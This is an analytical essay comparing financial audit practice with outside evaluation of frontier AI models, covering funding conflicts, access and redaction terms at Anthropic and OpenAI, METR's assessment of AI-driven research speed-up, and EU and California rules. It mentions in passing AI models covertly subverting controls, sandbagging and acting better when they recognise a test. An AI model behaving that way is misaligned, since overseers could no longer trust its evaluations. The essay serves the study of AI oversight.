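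Some evidence supports this view, since even in Gujarat's old market, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But that market produced false reports on a large scale, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without regulators, even where a few large firms dominate. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's, which had strong reputations to protect, both settled with the US government over inflated ratings they gave mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis. Well-known failures are a biased sample, however, because people rarely write about auditors who refused to oblige a client.

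The defence is weaker for AI evaluators. An evaluator with four developers as clients, each paying $5 million, would gain by lying to keep one of them if the chance of exposure was below 25%, because each client provides a quarter of its income. Exposure is also less likely, because a faulty model used only inside a developer may never fail in public as a bad bond does. If Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman are right, a biased evaluator never makes this calculation, because she believes her own report.

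### Where AI evaluators get their money

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. According to its *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems. It also turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Most of its income comes from philanthropists, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It had received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

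METR needs large sums partly because it has to compete with AI developers on pay. Its head, Elizabeth Barnes, explains that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers. METR also relies on significant quantities of free tokens, meaning free use of the models. OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, were worth $400,000. A developer annoyed by a report could stop supplying tokens, though it could not cut METR's salaries.

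Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, and pays it directly. The two companies were already partners. eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025) reported a multi-year alliance with a joint business group, centred on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The alliance also covers AI products for banks, health companies and public services. Accenture will find these products easier to sell if customers trust Claude, so a harsh report on Claude's safeguards could hurt Accenture's sales.

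The accountants' Code bars an audit firm from having a close business relationship with a client unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest in it is immaterial. A joint business group would be hard to fit within that exception. Unlike a small evaluator, Accenture could lose Anthropic's evaluation fee with little effect on its finances, but it has more at stake in the alliance. Tom's Guide reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

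Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It said the work was important and urgent enough to justify paying Accenture, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

Other evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, a start-up that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, announced $40 million of funding in August 2026. Its investors will want a return, which is less of a problem if the income comes from businesses choosing between models than if it comes from the developers whose models Vals AI ranks. The research organisation Epoch AI has mixed sources of income, and the paid collaborations it lists include model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024.

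Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for their budgets. Anthropic names both among its outside testers. But the governments that fund them have interests too. CNBC reports that President Trump is unwilling to impede the growth of an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. His administration would probably not welcome an American institute's finding that a leading model has a serious fault.

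### Donors who also invest in AI

METR's refusal of developers' money does not satisfy Joe Bak-Coleman. His article of 28 November traces connections between AI companies, members of the AI Evaluator Forum, and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman discusses.

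Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a body called "Cleaner Futures" evaluating them. He also applies METR's conflict-of-interest test to the whole field. The test is whether an unaffiliated, reasonable person who knew all the details would have materially less trust in an assessment. He thinks the public might well have less.

Evidence from credit rating agencies suggests that an evaluator's indirect ties to the companies it rates can affect its judgements. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, studied the decade after Moody's sold shares to the public, when two investors held about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated the bonds of companies important to those two investors more favourably than S&P did, and the gap was wider where the investors held larger stakes for longer.

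A donor has less power over a charity than a large shareholder has over a company, because a donor has no votes and receives no profits, but a donor can stop giving. As worded, METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier developers does not cover outside investors in those developers.

Bak-Coleman expects two replies: that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that individual conduct doesn't matter because the structure undermines public trust. This dismisses the replies too quickly, because whether a donor can still profit from a developer's success is part of the structure, and a reasonable observer would want to know it. He also doesn't show that any donor has changed an evaluator's findings.

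It is also unclear which way these donors would bias an evaluator. Many give because they fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, so an evaluator who wanted to please them might exaggerate a danger. An investor would prefer reassuring findings, and the same donor may have both motives.

Publishing a list of donors and their AI holdings would help readers judge the evaluators' bias but might not reduce it. In an abstract reprinted by Decision Science News, Cain, Moore and Loewenstein warn that disclosing a conflict may increase bias, because advisers then feel morally licensed to give in to it. Capping each donor's share of the budget would do more to reduce bias, as would multi-year gifts that donors cannot withdraw over an unwelcome finding.

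### Other ways to choose and pay

The Gujarat package suggests that, under any alternative, the developer should not choose the evaluator or control the fee, the fee should cover proper work, and someone should recheck a random sample of that work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Rechecks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Possible, if the fund pays for them | Developers can stop contributing |
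| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer, at a fixed fee, or a fund | Possible, if the regulator orders them | Needs a law and enough evaluators |
| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Only if another body repeats the tests | Political pressure; public-sector pay |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | Claims, but only after harm | Little interest in losses above the policy limit |

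*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. Five companies paying $10 million each would supply $50 million a year, enough for up to 50 AAL-2 audits at the minimum cost of $1 million each given by Brundage and colleagues. A developer that rented its computing power instead of building data centres might contribute very little under this formula, so total spending on computing would be a better basis.

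Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, should start the fund. The fund would meet the first two Gujarat conditions as long as the developers kept paying, but they would be least likely to pay after a damaging report. A levy required by law would remove that weakness.

Fathom proposes that governments license evaluators, and California has passed a law along these lines. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation system. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, but auditors under Gujarat's old system also had certificates, which they could lose for false reports. If developers can choose among licensed evaluators, evaluators will still win business by being lenient.

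Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than randomly assigning auditors to textile plants. A regulator might find only a few evaluators with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and a newcomer could spend months learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need that kind of preparation. The regulator could randomly pick an evaluator from a short list for each three-year term and let the developer reject one name on security grounds.

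Rechecks would be easier to introduce, because they need no change in who pays. Suppose an evaluator runs 60 tests and misreports five of them. A second evaluator who repeats 12 of the tests, chosen at random, has a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. The developer would have to keep the same version of the model available, and the second evaluator would have to allow for results that vary from run to run. Rechecking judgements is less conclusive, since two honest people can read a transcript differently, but if the first evaluator's judgement favoured the developer in every disagreement, that would be some evidence of bias.

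Insurers are the only payers in the table who lose money when an evaluator is too lenient. Koivula and Tlaie cite a German example: after a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. Insurers could similarly offer lower premiums to AI developers that pass a credible evaluation. But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous, and AI accidents may be too rare for that. Policies also limit what an insurer pays. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial reason to buy tests for the larger disaster. Koivula and Tlaie add that developers will need insurance only if the law holds them responsible for the harm.

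Public funding suits the evaluation of dangers that no insurer will cover, and a government can provide it whether or not developers approve. The government would have to pay enough to compete with developers for staff, as Barnes has found. A levy on developers, paid into a fund they do not control, could cover that cost without drawing on taxes.

None of these arrangements would stop an embedded evaluator from coming to see things as the developer's staff do after months of working beside them. One precaution is to have a colleague who has never met the staff review the evidence and write down her own conclusion before reading the embedded evaluator's draft.

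## Access to the company and control over publication

Even an evaluator who takes no money from a developer needs access to its records and staff, and she may need its permission to publish what she learns. Auditors have detailed rules on access, but they seldom need permission to publish because their reports give a conclusion and leave the evidence in the audit file.

### When an auditor cannot get the evidence

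Suppose the pump maker's finance director refuses to let the auditor into a foreign warehouse that supposedly holds $600,000 of stock. Accountants call this a scope limitation. Under ISA 705, the IAASB's standard on modified opinions, the auditor asks managers to lift it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the directors who oversee them and looks for other evidence, such as the warehouse owner's records.

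If there is no other evidence, the auditor has to judge how much of the accounts the gap affects. The $600,000 is above the $200,000 that this auditor treats as material, but it concerns only one figure. The auditor can therefore give a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the stock that nobody could check. If the finance director had withheld the whole sales ledger, the doubt would be pervasive, because sales affect profit, tax and customer debts. The auditor would then have to resign or, if resigning is impractical or illegal, disclaim an opinion by telling readers that they cannot give one.

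An auditor needs sufficient evidence to give an adverse opinion, which states that misstatements in the accounts are both material and pervasive.

| The auditor's problem | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error that managers will not correct | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Resignation or disclaimer |

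A bank that reads an adverse opinion on a company's accounts knows that the accounts are wrong. If the auditor issues a disclaimer instead, the bank knows only that the auditor could not tell whether they were wrong, perhaps because managers hid the records or a fire destroyed them.

Auditors must check for restrictions on their access before they start an audit. ISA 210, the standard on agreeing the terms of an audit, requires managers to accept that auditors will have unrestricted access to any staff they need to question. If managers insist on a limit that would prevent the auditor from giving an opinion, the auditor must normally turn the work down.

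AI evaluators have no standard categories of opinion, as auditors do, so readers have to work out from the text whether an evaluator found a problem or lacked the evidence to judge. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. METR found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, not that the risk was high. This is closer to an auditor's reason for a disclaimer of opinion than for an adverse opinion.

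### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for embedded evaluators, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information. Those in the third also have access like an employee's, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second tier. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and came with more limited rights.

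OpenAI agreed a separate task with each of its four assessors and has no published access tiers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Evaluator | Task and access | Who approves publication | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|---|
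| METR at Anthropic (six people, announced 15 October) | Risks, incidents and safety practices; office space, company hardware and internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | METR | Narrow categories agreed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Anthropic | Any passage, since Anthropic must approve the text |
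| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Model evaluations, attacks on safeguards, and tests of whether models behave as intended | Anthropic, on its terms for new evaluators | Any passage, on the same terms |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer; code, training data and unfinished versions of models, for agreed claims, models and periods | Apollo Research | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
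| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR, on OpenAI's stated policy | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training | Transluce, on the same policy | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers | Goodfire, on the same policy | Confidential information |

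In one of its two assessments at OpenAI, METR will look for dangerous behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed, and can decide for itself what to investigate. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of the other assessment, on whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour, was still under discussion in November. Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results when it decides whether to release a model. That study could show whether a bad result would stop a release, which no test of a model can show.

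### The pledge and the open letter

In September, Altman pledged "employee-like access". The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September went into more detail. More than 100 people had signed it by the time it was published, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, who would benefit from its terms. The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions only for the data of customers and other third parties. It also says evaluators should be able to talk candidly with relevant staff one to one and to reach the company's board directly.

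METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to this. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. But Anthropic withholds model architecture, which the letter does not list as an exception. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers. It says it generally tries to share such details after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason. Architecture can matter to safety. For instance, an evaluator who reads a model's written reasoning needs to know whether the design also lets the model reason in a form that people cannot read.

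Anthropic's other arrangements fall further short of the letter's conditions. It calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, which SecureBio does not have. Accenture's commercial alliance with Anthropic conflicts with the condition on other business.

OpenAI did more than Anthropic to meet the letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise, but it gave them less access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees. Apollo Research may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*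 (2026).

Such a rule could deter the employees whom an evaluator most needs to hear from. Suppose an engineer thinks her manager ignored a warning about a model. If she is not on the approved list, she cannot tell Apollo the details until her employer knows she wants to talk. An audit firm could not accept these terms for a financial audit, because ISA 210 requires unrestricted access to staff.

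OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo can also suggest names for the approved list, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A narrow task is acceptable in itself, since accountants also accept engagements that cover one part of a company's activities. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting controls and that no model has attempted to subvert them during internal use. If Apollo can see all the relevant records for the agreed models and periods, it can reach a sound conclusion about them. Under the agreement, OpenAI may withhold records for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo would have a scope limitation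 if those records bore on the four claims.

### Who controls the text

A year earlier, evaluators had much weaker publication rights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduced parts of its contracts, which required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The contracts also treated the output of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators published reports. But the approval clause did not limit OpenAI to those two grounds, so an evaluator with a damaging and accurate finding had no contractual right to publish it.

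METR got better terms for its industry-wide *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The participating companies had no right to approve the text, but any of them could leave the project silently before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account. If the companies with the worst records left unnoticed, the report would make the industry look safer than it is.

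By September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of these people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

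Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A week later, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can also say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing the redacted content.

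A developer can influence a report without a veto. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redacted confidential information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. No contract term would have prevented that, because the investigators made these choices themselves. They could publish the developer's comments and their replies alongside the report, so that readers could see which changes the developer requested.

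Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Part of this rule is ordinary audit practice, since auditors cannot rely on staff answers alone. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo would want the reward data anyway, and if it found them, it could publish the result without OpenAI's help. The rule becomes a problem if the run took place outside the agreed period. Apollo may then be unable to see the data, in which case it could publish the finding only if OpenAI, which the finding would embarrass, attested to it. If OpenAI refused, readers might learn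 of the refusal but not what the engineer had alleged.

An auditor in the same position could describe the missing evidence and modify the opinion. Apollo will have to do something similar in its two reports, which are to list the questions it could not assess. The more precisely it can describe each question, the more useful the list will be. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about rewards in one training run" than from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

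### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the fullest example of how redaction affects a report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, because a large speed-up could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work began before Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it.

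Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much faster it was improving its models, and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR's team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. The assessment disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic, which are a separate reason for caution.

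Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

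METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of it. In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

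Readers can check little of METR's evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The redactions also prevented it from giving some more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot examine the finding in which METR had least confidence.

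Published benchmark scores do not replace the missing evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument fails only when one includes the scores of Anthropic's internal models.

Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and the METR team disagreed about it. METR concluded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal when the stakes are so high. This admission helps readers see the central estimate as the opinion of a small, informed and divided team. Another team with the same evidence might not share it.

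### Which opinion an auditor would have given

A scope limitation stops an auditor from seeing evidence. METR saw the evidence that was withheld from its readers, so the redactions alone would not have required an auditor to modify an opinion. Readers of an audit report never see the evidence either. The pump maker's bank receives a few pages of conclusions and none of the customers' letters. It can accept this because the auditor works to published standards, inspectors can open the audit file, and investors can sue over negligent work. METR follows AEF-1, but no inspector checks its files, so its readers lose more when they cannot see the evidence.

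METR published its own estimate of the speed-up and, on the same day, a companion piece that assessed Anthropic's August claims, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This resembles an auditor's qualified opinion, which accepts the main conclusion except on one point that the evidence did not settle.

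The answer changes if that one point is the whole claim. The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. An auditor asked about that sentence alone would probably have had to disclaim an opinion. A figure so close to 2, from uncertain data, cannot give reasonable assurance that the true value is below 2. It also does not show that the statement was false, so an adverse opinion would be unjustified.

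According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version of its safety report that its central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible" that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out this uncertainty. Auditors treat a material omission as a misstatement, so an auditor could have asked Anthropic to publish the range and qualified the opinion if it refused. This is a good argument for letting evaluators see private versions of safety reports, since nobody could have noticed the omission from the public version alone.

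### The case for secrecy

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by arguing that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger that METR was worried about.

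The second ground is serious. If a change to the training process had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, a full account of the evidence might let several competitors copy it within months. Evaluators have also accepted some redactions after reading the hidden text. In March 2026, METR (2026) checked five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that disclosing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about one of the redactions.

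Reuters reports that developers also feared evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring people from working at two developers at once. An employee's presence would protect secrets but discourage frank interviews, and METR has asked developers to allow private ones. Logging the files that evaluators open would deter leaks with less harm. A ban on working at two developers would be damaging in such a small field, particularly if it covered whole organisations, because METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic relies instead on separation within METR, where even researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

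The roadmap argument is strongest where the public most needs the evidence. The faster AI research accelerates, the more valuable the explanation is to rivals, and the more reason the developer has to redact it. The Forum's letter would not prevent this, since it allows redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety, but it does require the redaction process to be time-limited. A training method that gives a company an advantage may be common knowledge a year later, so Anthropic could agree to review each redacted passage after 12 months and publish it unless the original reason still applied.

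Anthropic could give readers a second opinion sooner by letting another evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, read METR's unredacted report and say publicly whether the evidence supported its conclusions. Competitors would learn almost nothing, and the public would no longer depend on one team's reading of ambiguous evidence.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners keep most of what they see confidential, which seems to support the developers' case for confidentiality, but they report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR has no such power over Anthropic, and a passage that Anthropic redacts from METR's report may never reach anyone who has it.

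## Who enforces the standards on evaluators

Bank examiners and auditors both answer to a regulator. If the pump maker's auditor takes the finance director's word for what is in a warehouse, her firm, her licensing board, public inspectors and angry investors could hold her to account later. An AI evaluator who did the same would mostly risk embarrassment. Rules in Europe and California now apply to AI evaluators but do not yet provide for routine inspection of their finished work.

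### What stands behind an auditor's duties

In the United States, certified public accountants must pass an exam and gain experience to get a licence from a state board, which can also revoke it. Before an audit firm issues its opinion on a listed company, someone from outside the audit team, usually another partner, has to review the team's most important judgements. This reviewer might ask why nobody visited the warehouse, but a partner shares in the firm's profits and so has some reason to avoid such questions.

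Until 2002, the main outside check on a large American audit firm was a review by another audit firm. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review, which Andersen announced in January 2002, a month after its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt. Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. In 2000 it had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and its clients left. The firm had already collapsed when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

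Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with it. The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, punishes violations and inspects firms, every year if they have more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years if they have fewer. Its inspectors choose which files to open and can demand documents and testimony. A firm that refuses can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies. For intentional or reckless violations, the Act set maximum fines of $15 million for a firm and $750,000 for an individual, and these limits have since risen with inflation. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm cannot retaliate against the inspectors by withholding money.

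From 2015, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from current and recently departed PCAOB staff. KPMG staff then improved some of the files. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Files improved for inspectors reveal little about a firm's other files, just as a model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than elsewhere. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

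The PCAOB is also politically insecure despite its legal powers. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision because it broke the rules on what a budget bill may contain. More than 20 years after Enron, many legislators evidently no longer thought auditors needed a separate inspectorate.

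Courts are the last check, and how much they deter an auditor depends on who may sue. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable for ordinary negligence to a lender that had no contract with them. It feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Later securities laws gave some investors stronger claims. The court's worry applies even more to AI evaluators, since an accident with a model could hurt people worldwide who have never heard of the evaluator. Unless legislators create a specific right to sue, lawsuits will probably do little to deter careless evaluators.

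### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer can show that it complies by following the European Commission's voluntary code, whose *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on outside evaluators.

A developer that signs agrees to have qualified outside evaluators test its models for these risks, in addition to testing them itself. It may skip the outside testing if a model is as safe as an earlier one that has already been through it. It may also skip it if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the lack of an outside evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With only a few dozen evaluators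 in the world, developers could often have an honest reason to use the second exception.

Evaluators count as independent if they have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and reach their conclusions free from its control. The definition does not specify how much money amounts to dependence. An evaluator that earned a quarter of its income from one developer would exceed the accountants' 15% threshold for a single important client, but a European official could reasonably find it either independent or dependent. An official assessing Accenture would have to decide whether its joint business group with Anthropic made it dependent.

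The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, has started to develop a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published with the workshop report on 21 October, mentions that participants suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The report gives the Office's current views, which may change. Since the Office also judges whether developers comply with the Act, an evaluator with a low score could lose clients even without a formal licensing system.

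Under the Code, a regulator also gets more evidence than the public, which gets at most a summary. The developer must send the AI Office a report on each model, with no redactions except those required by national security law. It must attach any reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The developer's report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. In the example of the safeguard that blocked 99% of dangerous requests, all five samples would have been single messages in English, which might have led an official to ask about other kinds of request.

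Developers also promise some evaluators free access to a model after its release, and agree not to retaliate against them for publishing, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data. A developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself increase the danger. These terms put evaluators in a far stronger position than OpenAI's 2025 contracts did, which required written approval.

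Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code contains no penalty for careless evaluators and does not require them to be sceptical. The closest it comes is requiring developers to test for unexpected behaviour, use methods that make it harder for a model to underperform on purpose, and list the foreseeable conditions under which their argument for safety would no longer hold. This list resembles a safety engineer's list of defeaters, except that developers write it about their own argument.

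### Evaluators appointed by the Commission

The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. The scoring system discussed in July does not cover these experts, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited it to evaluators engaged by developers. Draft rules from March 2026 would let the Commission access a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and give it every level of access that the developer's staff have. The Commission could also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what was being tested.

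The draft is much weaker on conflicts of interest. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) objects that the draft considers only the preceding 12 months, omits ties such as research funding and free computing, and does not require experts to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who have worked in the drug industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare interests from the previous five years.

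Uuk's remedy allows for the shortage of experts. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from a developer if they had no current ties to one. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would exclude them, and the Commission would consider older ties to the company under evaluation. From the start, experts would publish their interests and not take jobs with developers for 12 months after their appointment. An engineer could therefore leave a developer now to become an evaluator but could not go straight back. This removes one reason to write a favourable report, though it might also deter some engineers from leaving.

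### California's two laws

European rules mainly bind developers. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that regulate evaluators. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, the independent verification organisation (IVO).

Both laws concern a "covered AI audit". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a copy of the enacted text, defines this as an assessment of controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows California's required safety procedures would presumably qualify. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up might not, so an unregistered evaluator could perhaps still produce the kind of report that matters most to the public. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

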